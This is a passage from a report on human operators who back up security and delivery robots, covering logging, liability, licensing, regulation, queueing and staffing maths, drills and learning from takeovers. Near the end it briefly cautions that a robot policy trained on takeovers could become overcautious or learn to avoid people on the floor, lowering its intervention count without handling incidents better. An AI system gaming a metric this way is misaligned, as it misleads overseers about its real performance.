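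The insurer doesn't need to see any video, since a fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entry. However, an intruder with full control of the robot could write false entries from then on, so the operations centre should keep its own record of the commands it sent, which investigators can compare with the robot's. Interiano explains that Aurora, a driverless truck company, does part of this by starting a recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool and linking it to that person's user ID.

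Even a perfect log couldn't show whether the customer in Saratov was in on a joke, but investigators would have good reason to ask if it recorded the same routine running twice that morning in front of the same counter.

### Who may have to answer for an injury

Robots have already hurt children in public. In 2016, a Knightscope robot ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a Californian shopping centre. The company apologised for what it called a "freakish accident", but said the robot had veered away and the child had run backwards into it, according to 404 Media. In 2026, a robot performing martial arts in a botanical garden in the Chinese city of Urumqi accidentally kicked a child in the stomach, Monitor reports. Liability in such cases depends on national law and on what went wrong, so the following is only a general guide.

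If a guard controlling a humanoid carelessly hits a visitor with its arm, the visitor can often claim against the security company that employs the guard, because many legal systems hold employers liable for what their staff do at work. The guard could still face personal consequences, including a criminal charge, for reckless or deliberate harm. The company could also be liable for its own failings if it gave the guard no training or put one person in charge of too many robots.

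The site owner may share the blame if it allowed the robot into a crowded area against the maker's instructions or disconnected the stop button. The maker is the obvious party to blame if the robot's arm moved in a way the guard never commanded. If the robot was hijacked, the hijacker is to blame but may be impossible to find, so the victim is likely to ask whether the maker had left a known flaw unfixed or the security company had failed to install the update.

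The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against makers easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Victims must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a maker that can't produce a robot's logs could lose the case.

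The companies should agree in advance, by contract, who pays for which kind of failure and who keeps the evidence. The contract divides the costs among them, but it usually can't take away the victim's right to sue.

### Guard licences across borders

Guard licensing laws are mostly written for guards who work on site. US states set their own rules, and a licence from one often isn't valid in another. If a guard in Texas speaks to a trespasser through a robot in California, the guarding arguably happens in California. There seems to be no settled rule for humanoids.

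Guards who work from a control room may still need a licence. British law requires one for many contract staff who use cameras to watch the public or identify people. Guards who can also move a robot's arms would struggle to argue that they don't need one. If the control room and the robot are in different jurisdictions, the cautious course is to meet the requirements of both unless the regulators confirm in writing that one licence is enough. A company should also check its insurance, which may exclude work by unlicensed staff.

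### The dispute over overseas operators

The same question has arisen on a larger scale with driverless cars. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and roughly 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. In a February letter to the company, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argued that all remote agents should be in the United States. It warned that hostile actors could physically seize a foreign centre and gain influence over thousands of vehicles, and that foreign laws might apply to passengers' data. It also objected that many remote agents in the industry don't have to hold a driving licence, and Markey later added in a report that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one.

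Politicians from both parties share this concern. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate foreign-based operators (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Markey, a Democrat, found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use foreign-based operators, and his office has promised a bill on operators' location, qualifications and connection delay.

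Waymo replies that its overseas agents only give advice, hold Philippine licences, learn American road rules and retrain every six months. The company bans personal electronic devices from the operations floor and can move work to another centre if one fails. It keeps the most difficult tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a specialist team in the United States. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped car.

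Markey gives no example in his letter of anyone seizing an operations centre, and an attacker could also break into one in Michigan. His point about foreign law is stronger, because encryption can't protect a recording from a government that can order local staff to open it. Waymo also concedes, by the way it divides the work, that location matters for some tasks. Koopman thinks the useful question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

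For security robots, the division should probably be stricter. A guard abroad could help a robot past some boxes, but an incident requires someone who knows what local law allows a guard to do and can reach the right emergency services. Dialling the emergency number in Manila, for example, won't connect a guard to emergency services in Dallas. The extra delay in communicating with a distant centre also matters once a guard controls the robot's arms directly.

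Few laws on remote driving specify where the operator must be. According to Markey's letter, Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the United States. But the letter's source for this dates from 2020, so a company should check for newer rules.

### European rules on remote supervision

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for autonomous mobile machines. A remote supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine, including warnings of danger. In this role, the supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must also be able to see the area where the machine is working, directly or through cameras.

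These rules would let a guard send a humanoid away from a fire exit, but they don't seem to let the guard make it reach for a shoe. A maker would probably have to treat direct control as a separate mode, in which the guard is the machine's driver, and also meet the requirements for remotely controlled machines. The regulation also requires safety-critical software to be protected against corruption, and the machine to keep evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. That evidence should make hidden changes to a robot easier to find.

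The AI Act also requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware that they may tend to trust it too much. For example, an operator might accept a robot's labelling of a collapsed cleaner as a heap of coats.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Which date applies to a guard robot, if either does, depends on what its AI does. Patrolling a corridor doesn't automatically make the robot high-risk, but recognising people's faces from a distance could. For that use, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so a lone night guard wouldn't be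 enough.

### The American restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new foreign-made models of mobile robots, including humanoids. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. One reason the FCC (2026) gives is that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can still sell models that are already authorised.

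The restriction applies to allies as well as China, so a new humanoid built in Norway needs an exemption too. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as domestic if it is built in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Makers of other robots can apply to the Department of War for approval until 1 January 2028.

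The test is based on where a robot comes from, so a robot with poor security can pass it. An American-made humanoid with a serious flaw in its remote control passes, while a well-protected Norwegian one fails. Sidley points out that foreign design doesn't count against a robot under the basic test, although the department asks about it when a maker applies for an exemption. A buyer therefore still has to check the security of a robot's remote connection, even if the robot is legal to sell.

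Without a waiver, FCC rules would have prevented makers from sending even security fixes to covered robots already in use. The FCC granted a waiver for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029, but not for hardware changes. If a flaw is in a chip, a security company may have to disconnect the robot from remote control or replace it.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July 2026 with a narrower rule that would ban the military from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China. The FCC's restriction doesn't affect federal purchases, so without such a law, a military base could still buy a foreign humanoid that a private warehouse could not.

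## How many robots one operator can back up

An operator has to be free to answer when a robot calls for help, and whether robot guards save money depends largely on the cost of keeping that operator on duty. One operator can cover dozens of robots if they rarely need help. But calls overlap, especially during a fire or a power cut, when a late answer can do the most harm.

### A ceiling of 81 robots

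Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple formula for the number of robots that one person can keep working:

robots per operator = (time a robot runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a robot patrols for 8 hours (480 minutes) between calls and each call takes 6 minutes, the formula gives 480 ÷ 6 + 1 = 81 robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other 80 run unaided, and the first robot needs help again just as the operator finishes with the last.

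This is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator never pauses and that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. If calls come at random and vary in length, a robot in a fleet of 81 waits about 40 minutes on average. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, also point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula ignores false alarms.

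Sellers can easily overstate how long a robot runs unaided and understate how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot runs longer unaided if it moves more slowly, so a guard robot that stood in the lobby all night would score very well. They also argue that most of the effort of an intervention is mental. If a guard needs another 3 minutes per call to understand the scene and write a report, the maximum number of robots that guard can back up drops from 81 to 54.

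The operator also has to remember what each robot is doing, which gets harder as the fleet grows. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure the number of robots a person can handle. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight. Users in that task assigned goals to the robots, which takes more attention than waiting for a patrol robot to call, so a guard could probably cover more than eight.

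*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives more recent inputs from a laboratory robot that was learning four tasks. The robot needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes on the most demanding one, a test-tube task. The paper estimates that one operator shared by ten such robots would be busy 31% of the time on that task and 8.5% on the easiest. The formula would therefore allow one operator to back up between 33 and 118 robots, depending on the task. But the paper warns that these averages don't limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

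### How long a robot waits

If each robot in a fleet of 40, about half the ceiling, calls once every 8 hours on average, one operator receives 5 calls an hour. At 6 minutes a call, the operator could answer 10 an hour, so they are busy half the time, and half the calls arrive while they are helping another robot.

The *Erlang C formula*, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the chance that every operator is busy when a call comes in. It needs only the number of operators and the amount of work arriving. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary widely and that callers wait as long as they have to. The average wait is then

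average wait = chance that all operators are busy ÷ spare capacity

where the spare capacity is how many more calls per hour the operators could answer. Two operators can answer 20 calls an hour and get 5, so they have a spare capacity of 15. Both are busy 10% of the time, and 0.1 ÷ 15 of an hour is 24 seconds.

| Operators on duty | Chance that a call has to wait | Average wait | Calls per day that wait over 10 minutes |
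|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 minutes | 26 |
| 2 | 10% | 24 seconds | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2 seconds | 0.03 |

The last column matters most for security because, even with an average wait of 24 seconds, one person a day waits more than 10 minutes. A third operator reduces these long waits to about one a month.

Operators can respond quickly only if at least one of them is usually free. With two operators, each is busy for only 15 minutes an hour, so a manager might be tempted to cut one. Doing so would make the average wait 15 times as long.

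Long calls increase waiting times disproportionately. If every call took exactly 6 minutes, robots would wait an average of 3 minutes for a single operator instead of 6. A guard who spends half an hour on the phone to the police holds up every robot that calls in the meantime, so it helps if a colleague can take over the phone call.

### Ten calls at once

The Erlang C formula fails when one event makes many robots call for help at once. Suppose a fire alarm goes off in a large building and 10 robots meet closed fire doors, crowds or smoke. If there are two operators and each call takes 6 minutes, the first two robots get help immediately and the next two after 6 minutes. The last two wait 24 minutes, and the average wait is 12 minutes.

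Adding a third operator cuts the longest wait only to 18 minutes. The company would need ten operators to answer every robot at once, and eight of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

Preventing most of the robots' calls for help is cheaper than hiring enough operators to answer them all. If the building's alarm system tells the robots that there is a fire, they can follow stored instructions and clear the escape routes without asking an operator. An operator could also send the whole group one remote command, such as "move against the wall and wait". Both measures leave operators free to help a robot that needs them, such as one that has found someone on the stairs.

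On 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent requests faster than its remote agents could answer them. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The spike in requests delayed the answers, which added to the congestion.

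The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Other traffic was also at a standstill, so late answers from agents probably don't explain every stalled car.

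Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. A security company could make the same mistake by relying on a procedure that worked in a pilot with two robots per building. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. It also told city officials that it had created a system for prioritizing problems.

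### Answering the most urgent call first

Prioritizing urgent calls can shift the waiting to calls where delay does little harm, though it doesn't add operator time. Suppose one operator covers the 40 robots and a tenth of the calls are urgent. If urgent calls go to the front of the queue, their average wait falls from 6 minutes to about 3, while the others wait slightly longer. If the operator can also interrupt a routine call to take an urgent one, the average wait for urgent calls falls to 19 seconds.

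An operator can easily break off to take an urgent call while answering a question about a picture. If they are controlling a robot directly, they first have to make it hold still, and a robot that is propping a door open may need to let go of it safely. When another operator is free, it's better for them to take the urgent call.

A sensible order would put people in danger first, then intruders, then robots blocking an exit, and ordinary stuck robots last. But a robot with a minor problem may need help sooner if it is blocking other robots. After the San Francisco blackout, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some driverless cars were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. Similarly, a humanoid stuck in a lift doorway could trap every other robot on that floor.

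Operators shouldn't rely on the robot's label alone to decide which call to take first. If its software has mistaken a collapsed cleaner for an obstacle, the call will go to the back of the queue. In the fire example, the two operators could split the ten calls, spend 30 seconds looking at each, and start on the worst after two and a half minutes. Calls that have waited a long time should also move up the queue.

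### Sharing operators between buildings

If two buildings each have 40 robots and one operator, the average wait for an operator is 6 minutes. If the two operators share all 80 robots, the wait falls to 2 minutes, because one can help when the other is busy. If four such buildings share their four operators, it falls to about 31 seconds.

Waymo shares a pool of agents across its cars on a large scale. According to its letter to Markey, a contact typically lasts only seconds, after which the agent returns to the pool and takes the next request from any car.

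Sharing staff across buildings works less well for guards. Someone who covers 20 buildings can't know them all, and ADT's guards needed nine to twelve months to learn one. State licences can also divide the pool of operators, as Waymo's certification tests divide its agents. When few people can handle the hardest calls, those calls may wait while other staff are idle.

The buildings in a pool should also be far enough apart that a single storm or blackout doesn't hit them all. Otherwise a pool that works well on ordinary days will fail in a disaster.

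Reserve staff can help with surges that are too rare to justify permanent operators. Supervisors, trainers and technicians could learn to answer simple calls, provided they practise often enough to stay competent. Zoox, another driverless-car company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, according to its letter, can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. A security company could likewise reduce the number of active robots by ending routine patrols during an emergency, so that robots with nothing urgent to do stop generating calls.

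### Guards who have other duties

A guard in a security operations centre also answers the phone, watches cameras and lets in deliveries. These duties can make a seemingly generous staffing plan inadequate. Suppose the single operator with 40 robots also gets three other interruptions an hour, each lasting 6 minutes on average. The operator is then busy for 48 minutes an hour instead of 30, but the average wait for a robot rises from 6 minutes to 24.

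If the guard drops the other work whenever a robot calls, the robots' wait goes back to 6 minutes. Dropping the work is reasonable if the guard is handling a delivery but could be dangerous if the guard is directing colleagues to a fight. A company that uses the same people for both jobs should count the work from both when it calculates the number of robots per operator.

Operators also need breaks. According to May Mobility's letter, its remote agents take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes they work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. A guard working alone at night can't take a real break unless someone else covers the robots, which is another reason to have at least two operators in the pool.

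### Staffing figures from working services

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. However, many of those cars were parked, charging or being cleaned. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a car on the road averages 25 mph (40 km/h), about 950 cars were moving at any moment, or 14 per agent.

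The second number is a better guide to the workload because a parked car rarely needs help, but it depends heavily on the assumed speed. At an average of 15 mph, which is plausible in city traffic, there would be 23 moving cars per agent. Both numbers are averages over day and night, so an agent may have more moving cars to cover at rush hour.

None of this measures how busy the agents are. If a contact lasts 30 seconds, 14 cars would keep an agent fully occupied only if each car called again about six and a half minutes after its last contact ended. Waymo presumably keeps a lot of spare capacity for surges, and its agents also do other work, such as checking whether cars are clean.

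The number of robots one operator can back up can change quickly, as it did at Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin. Its delivery robots drive on the pavements and crossings of Seoul's Gangnam District. 변 (2026) reports the company's figures in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. When the robot service began in February 2025, one operator had to watch two or three robots continuously. One operator covered more than 10 by April 2026 and more than 20 by December.

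Better software and a change in operators' work let each Baemin operator back up more robots. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level. The company also stopped having operators watch every robot and now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. A security company that makes the same change loses one source of calls to its operators, because nobody is watching the video for incidents that the robots miss.

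The Seoul company hasn't shown that one person could cover 40 robots, because its whole fleet has only about 20. Together, the robots travel about 7,000 kilometres a month and operate 14 hours a day. If they move at 5 km/h, only three or four are moving at a time on average.

The 99.2% in the headline is also a share of distance, not of journeys. On a 2.5-kilometre delivery, the remaining 0.8% is 20 metres, so a robot could reach that score and still need help at one difficult crossing on every trip.

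A higher figure comes from operators in Manila who help robots restock shelves in the back rooms of Japanese convenience stores. Outsource Accelerator, a news site for the outsourcing industry, reports that each operator manages up to 50 robots made by the Tokyo company Telexistence, and that the robots falter about 4% of the time. If 50 robots worked constantly and needed help for 4% of that time, they would keep two operators busy full time. The 4% therefore probably refers to individual tasks, or the robots spend much of the day idle.

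A security company should assign fewer robots to each operator than stocking and delivery services do, even if its robots call for help just as rarely, because their problems can be much more urgent. When an operator responds late to a stocking or delivery robot, a shelf stays empty or a meal arrives cold. The security company should also count only the robots on patrol at the busiest hour, not those charging.

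### Intervention rates that car companies keep secret

The robots-per-operator formula depends on how often robots call for help. None of the seven driverless-car companies would tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars do this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then asked the road safety regulator to investigate.

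Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, since most never need an agent's answer. May Mobility said that companies don't measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

These are good reasons to publish better numbers, such as how many requests agents answered per thousand miles and how long each one took, but they don't justify publishing nothing. Motional's letter includes one statistic, that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Those figures are shares, so the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

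A buyer of security robots has more leverage than a senator because the buyer can refuse to sign the contract. The contract could require the supplier to report the number of calls per robot on patrol, the time operators spend on each call, and the longest waits, since averages alone would hide a night like the one in San Francisco.

### One operator for every robot

Some companies avoid waiting by giving each robot its own operator. Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive of Foundation, thinks this can't work for large fleets. In Asplund's interview with him, *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, he calculated that a robot working around the clock needs three operators, one per shift. A fleet of 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators, which he called "a logistical nightmare".

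Pathak's total is, if anything, too low. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At one post per robot, 10,000 robots would need 42,000 operators. Pathak wants the robots to work by themselves, but he still wants a person to step in when the software gets something wrong, and he would use the recordings to improve the software. Foundation sells robots on the promise of autonomy, so he has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

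Avatar Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, is taking the opposite approach. Operators in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines control its wheeled humanoids in warehouses, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. Avatar says the robots have helped to pack, sort and ship more than 900,000 products since December 2025. The case for this approach is that customers get useful work immediately, a person can deal with a crushed box or a missing label, and every task produces training data for later automation.

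The 900,000 products show that customers will pay for remote labour, but they don't refute Pathak. They average roughly 3,700 a day over the eight months to August 2026, which about five people working eight-hour shifts could handle at an assumed 100 products an hour each. Avatar also plans to automate more of the work over time, so the two companies mainly disagree about whether to sell robots before or after the software can do most of the job.

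Avatar's approach makes more sense in a warehouse than in a building at night. A warehouse operator is productive all day, while a guard with full-time control of a patrol robot would mostly walk it down empty corridors. The guard might notice something the software would miss, but people are poor at spotting rare events, as the laboratory experiment with 1,000 trials showed.

### Labour cost per robot

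Full-time control by American guards would cost more than a human guard post on site. Each robot would need 4.2 guards, who would cost about $168,000 a year at the average guard pay of about $40,000 reported by 404 Media. A guard post on site costs the same, and the company would also have to pay for the robot.

Sharing operators among robots greatly reduces the cost per robot. Keeping two operators on duty at all times requires 8.4 guards, who cost $336,000 a year. If they back up 40 robots, that is $8,400 per robot.

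Cheap labour abroad makes full-time control more competitive. AlgeriaTech's account doesn't give Avatar's wages, but Outsource Accelerator reports that Telexistence's operators in Manila earn roughly $250 to $315 a month. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts the average Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month. At the Manila rates, 4.2 operators for one robot would cost between $12,600 and $15,900 a year.

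| Arrangement, with cover around the clock | Wages per robot per year |
|---|---|
| One American guard for each robot | $168,000 |
| One operator in Manila for each robot | $12,600 to $15,900 |
| Three American guards for 40 robots | $12,600 |
| Two American guards for 40 robots | $8,400 |

Even at Manila wages, giving every robot its own operator costs at least as much as sharing three American guards among 40 robots. Those guards can also hold local licences and reach the right emergency services. The table leaves out payroll taxes, holidays, supervisors, equipment and the outsourcing company's profit. ADT's Ed Bacco expected operators to earn more than ordinary guards, but American operators would have to earn about 50% more before two of them cost as much per robot as the cheapest full-time control from Manila.

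The $8,400 is small compared with EVE's lease of about $50,000 a year, but only a large fleet can get the figure that low. ADT's first customer pilots had two robots per site. One dedicated operator on duty around the clock at each site would have cost $84,000 per robot a year in wages, well over the price of the lease. A small site therefore has to share operators with other buildings or give the job to a guard who is already there, and accept that the guard will sometimes be busy when the robot needs help.

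## Testing the backup and changing it as robots improve

Real incidents are too rare to show whether a backup works, so a security company has to stage its own, measure what happens, and use the results to decide which tasks still need a guard.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed incidents | Staged incidents that led to no call, divided by all staged incidents | Counting only the real incidents that somebody later discovered |
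| Time from call to useful action | Time until the guard speaks to someone, sends help or moves the robot to good effect | Stopping the clock when the guard opens the call |
| Successful takeovers | Takeovers in which the guard achieved what they took over to do, divided by all takeovers | Counting a smooth switch of control as a success |
| Harm during takeovers | Falls, dropped objects, damage and unwanted contact with people, per 100 takeovers | Leaving out near misses |
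| Repeat failures | Failures with the same cause within a month of a handback or a fix | Closing the case when the patrol resumes |

The company should report the slowest 5% of response times as well as the average, with separate figures for urgent calls and stuck robots. If a guard gives up on a jammed door and sends a colleague, the company should count the takeover as a failure, even though the guard made a good decision. It should also track repeat failures, because a fix may not work. Waymo's cars still passed some stopped school buses after Waymo said it had finished installing its fix.

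### Why fewer interventions can be bad news

Suppose a software update cuts a fleet's calls for help from 100 a month to 50. The robots may now open doors where they used to get stuck. They may also have become more confident that shapes on the floor are heaps of coats rather than people, which would make the building less safe. The drop is probably an improvement if the robots still miss only 1 of 20 staged incidents, as they did before the update. If they now miss 8, they are failing more often to call for help when they need it.

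The number of interventions also depends on the operator and the display. When Ai and colleagues had three operators correct a robot arm that was hanging up a mug, one controlled the arm for 34.6% of the first round and the other two for about 16%. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators of an automated car, so a better display can lower the count even if the car drives no better.

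Yin and colleagues, who trained a robot hand with the WHIRL system, took several precautions against this. Their operator followed a fixed rule and took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip. They also measured time under human control, so that a long rescue counted for more than a tap on the pedal:

share under human control = operator's steps in the last five attempts ÷ all steps in those attempts

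Finally, they tested each trained policy with the pedal disabled, so the operator could stop the robot in an emergency but couldn't rescue it. In a task where the robot pulled open a drawer, the share under human control ended at 1.8% with WHIRL and 11.3% with a simpler training method. Without any help, WHIRL's policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the simpler one in 15. WHIRL did better on both measures, so its robot probably needed less help because it performed better. The operator knew which method was running, though, which could have influenced when they pressed the pedal.

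Nikita Rudin, who runs the humanoid software company Flexion, wants the whole industry to publish data showing that robots depend less on people over time. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) argues that teleoperation becomes permanent without such data. He complains that companies count demonstrations and hours of footage, which don't show whether a robot can handle anything new. Flexion sells a simulation-based alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but a buyer can reasonably demand the same data. For a security robot, the data must include missed incidents, because a robot that never calls for help would otherwise look fully independent.

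### A drill programme

Guards need drills partly because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experience does little to prevent this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed similar patterns to novices.

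Airports use drills that interrupt work only briefly. A computer inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether fakes also help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the pictures contained a T. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after they answered. False alarms stayed rare. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra pictures.

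If this applies to guards, practicing only with a dummy lying face up in a corridor won't make them much better at spotting someone slumped in a chair. Staged incidents should vary as much as real ones might.

| Drill | How often | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged incident | Weekly | An actor or a heated dummy waits on the patrol route | Whether the robot calls, and the time to useful action |
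| Cut connection | Monthly | A technician disconnects the robot during a takeover | Whether it reaches a safe state, and when the guard sends someone |
| Simultaneous calls | Every three months | Ten robots call within a minute, one of them about an injured person | The longest wait, and the wait for the injured person |
| Wrong advice | Every three months | A supervisor deliberately gives the robot a wrong answer | Whether the robot acts on it |

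The dummy needs to be warm because a robot with a heat sensor might correctly ignore a cold one. If the robot walks past without calling, the drill has tested the robot but not the guard, so a colleague should trigger the call by hand. Someone on site should be able to stop any drill, particularly the one with wrong advice, and a real call always takes priority.

The guard should find out straight after a staged incident that it was a drill. But giving feedback after every call could backfire. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people became more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback on every picture, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Similarly, a guard who is repeatedly told that a suspicious shape was only a coat may come to expect false alarms.

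Cut connections should also stay infrequent because they could make guards distrust the robot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on automation in industrial plants, warns against faking failures of the automatic system to keep its operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Staged intruders give guards no such reason to doubt the robot.

### What 300 takeovers can prove

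Suppose a company has completed 300 takeovers without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n takeovers in a row going well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 takeovers without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the company can't rule out that 1 takeover in 100 will fail. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

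If a fleet of 40 robots makes a total of 5 calls an hour and every call leads to a takeover, it takes 60 hours to collect 300 routine takeovers. But if only 1 call in 1,000 involves an injured person, collecting 300 of those would take almost seven years. Live service can therefore show that guards are good at freeing stuck robots long before it shows much about how well they handle emergencies.

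The formula also works only if the takeovers are independent and resemble the ones the company wants to predict. If the same guard frees the same robot from the same doorway 300 times, the company learns little about other guards and other doors. A software update can also make old results obsolete. Repeating all 300 takeovers after each update is unrealistic, but a fixed set of 60 staged takeovers without a failure would at least show that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

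### How takeovers become training data

A takeover produces a recording of a situation the robot's control policy couldn't handle and of how a person handled it. In the simplest training method, engineers add the operator's movements to the original demonstrations and retrain the policy to imitate both. The robot then goes back to work, and operators correct it again when it fails in new ways.

In tests by Ai and colleagues, four rounds of training on corrections raised average success without help from 25.6% to 93.9% across eight tasks, some with a wheeled two-armed robot and others with robot arms. Adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 58.3%. Demonstrations mostly repeat what the robot can already do, while corrections concentrate on the moments when it fails. Working in rounds also helped. On a simulated fridge task, four rounds of 25 corrected attempts led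 to 90% success, compared with 80% for a single batch of 100.

*ROVE* tested the same method on a complete humanoid. A policy trained to copy every intervention did worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations. The operators' hesitation and false starts during the adaptation stage went into the training data as if they were good examples.

*ROVE*'s own method keeps these recordings but scores them. A separate program, called a critic, learns to estimate from the camera picture how well an attempt will turn out. Each time step costs 1 point and a failure costs 500, so a value of −300 means roughly that the robot is 300 steps from success. The method then scores each stretch of 16 steps:

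score = critic's value afterwards − critic's value before − 16

A 16-step stretch that raises the value from −300 to −270 scores 30 − 16 = 14. If the operator spends those 16 steps getting used to the robot's posture, the value stays at −300 and the stretch scores −16. The system labels roughly the best 30% of stretches as good. The policy trains on all the stretches, with their labels, and when the robot works alone, the software steers the policy towards the kind of movement labelled good.

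Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on putting bread into a toaster.

The method also relies on a 500-point penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, which keeps the critic from counting the operator's first movements as part of a recovery. In a version that scored stretches of 50 steps, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. The difference is only three trials in 20, which is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the explanation.

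Copying most likely worked for Ai and colleagues because motors kept the operator's controls in the same pose as the robot's arms, so the first seconds of a correction contained less fumbling. Their robots also had simple grippers instead of hands, and a program generated the corrective movements on the two simulated tasks. If the matching pose is the reason copying worked, a smoother takeover gives a company better training data as well as a safer robot.

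### What a whiteboard and a toaster can't show

*ROVE*'s final scores come from 20 trials with the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster. Gains this large are unlikely to arise by chance, but the true success rates could be from about 56% to 94% for the whiteboard and 69% to 96% for the toaster. Even a 96% success rate would be poor for a robot helping an injured person.

The tasks were also easy to repeat. The robot faced the same board and the same toaster each time, and anyone could see whether it had succeeded. Nobody walked through the scene, and the robot didn't have to walk. A security robot may meet only one burglar a year, so it can't learn from hundreds of similar failures, and the burglar will react to what it does. The hardest part of an incident is often working out what is happening, which neither task required.

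Learning from takeovers could teach a security robot the wrong behavior. WHIRL predicts when an operator is about to take over and steers the policy away from those situations. Yin and colleagues deliberately kept the prediction out of the robot's reward because it could make the policy overcautious. Takeovers reflect the operator's habits and spare attention as well as real danger. If operators take over whenever someone is on the floor, a security robot trained like this might learn to keep away from people on the floor, which would lower its intervention rate without making it any better at handling these incidents.

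The company should therefore keep some types of staged incident out of the training data and use them only for testing.

### Better robots and less practised guards

If training succeeds, the guard has less to do, but the remaining work is harder. Bainbridge described this problem in process plants, where operators took over from automatic control when something went wrong. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the others to the operators.

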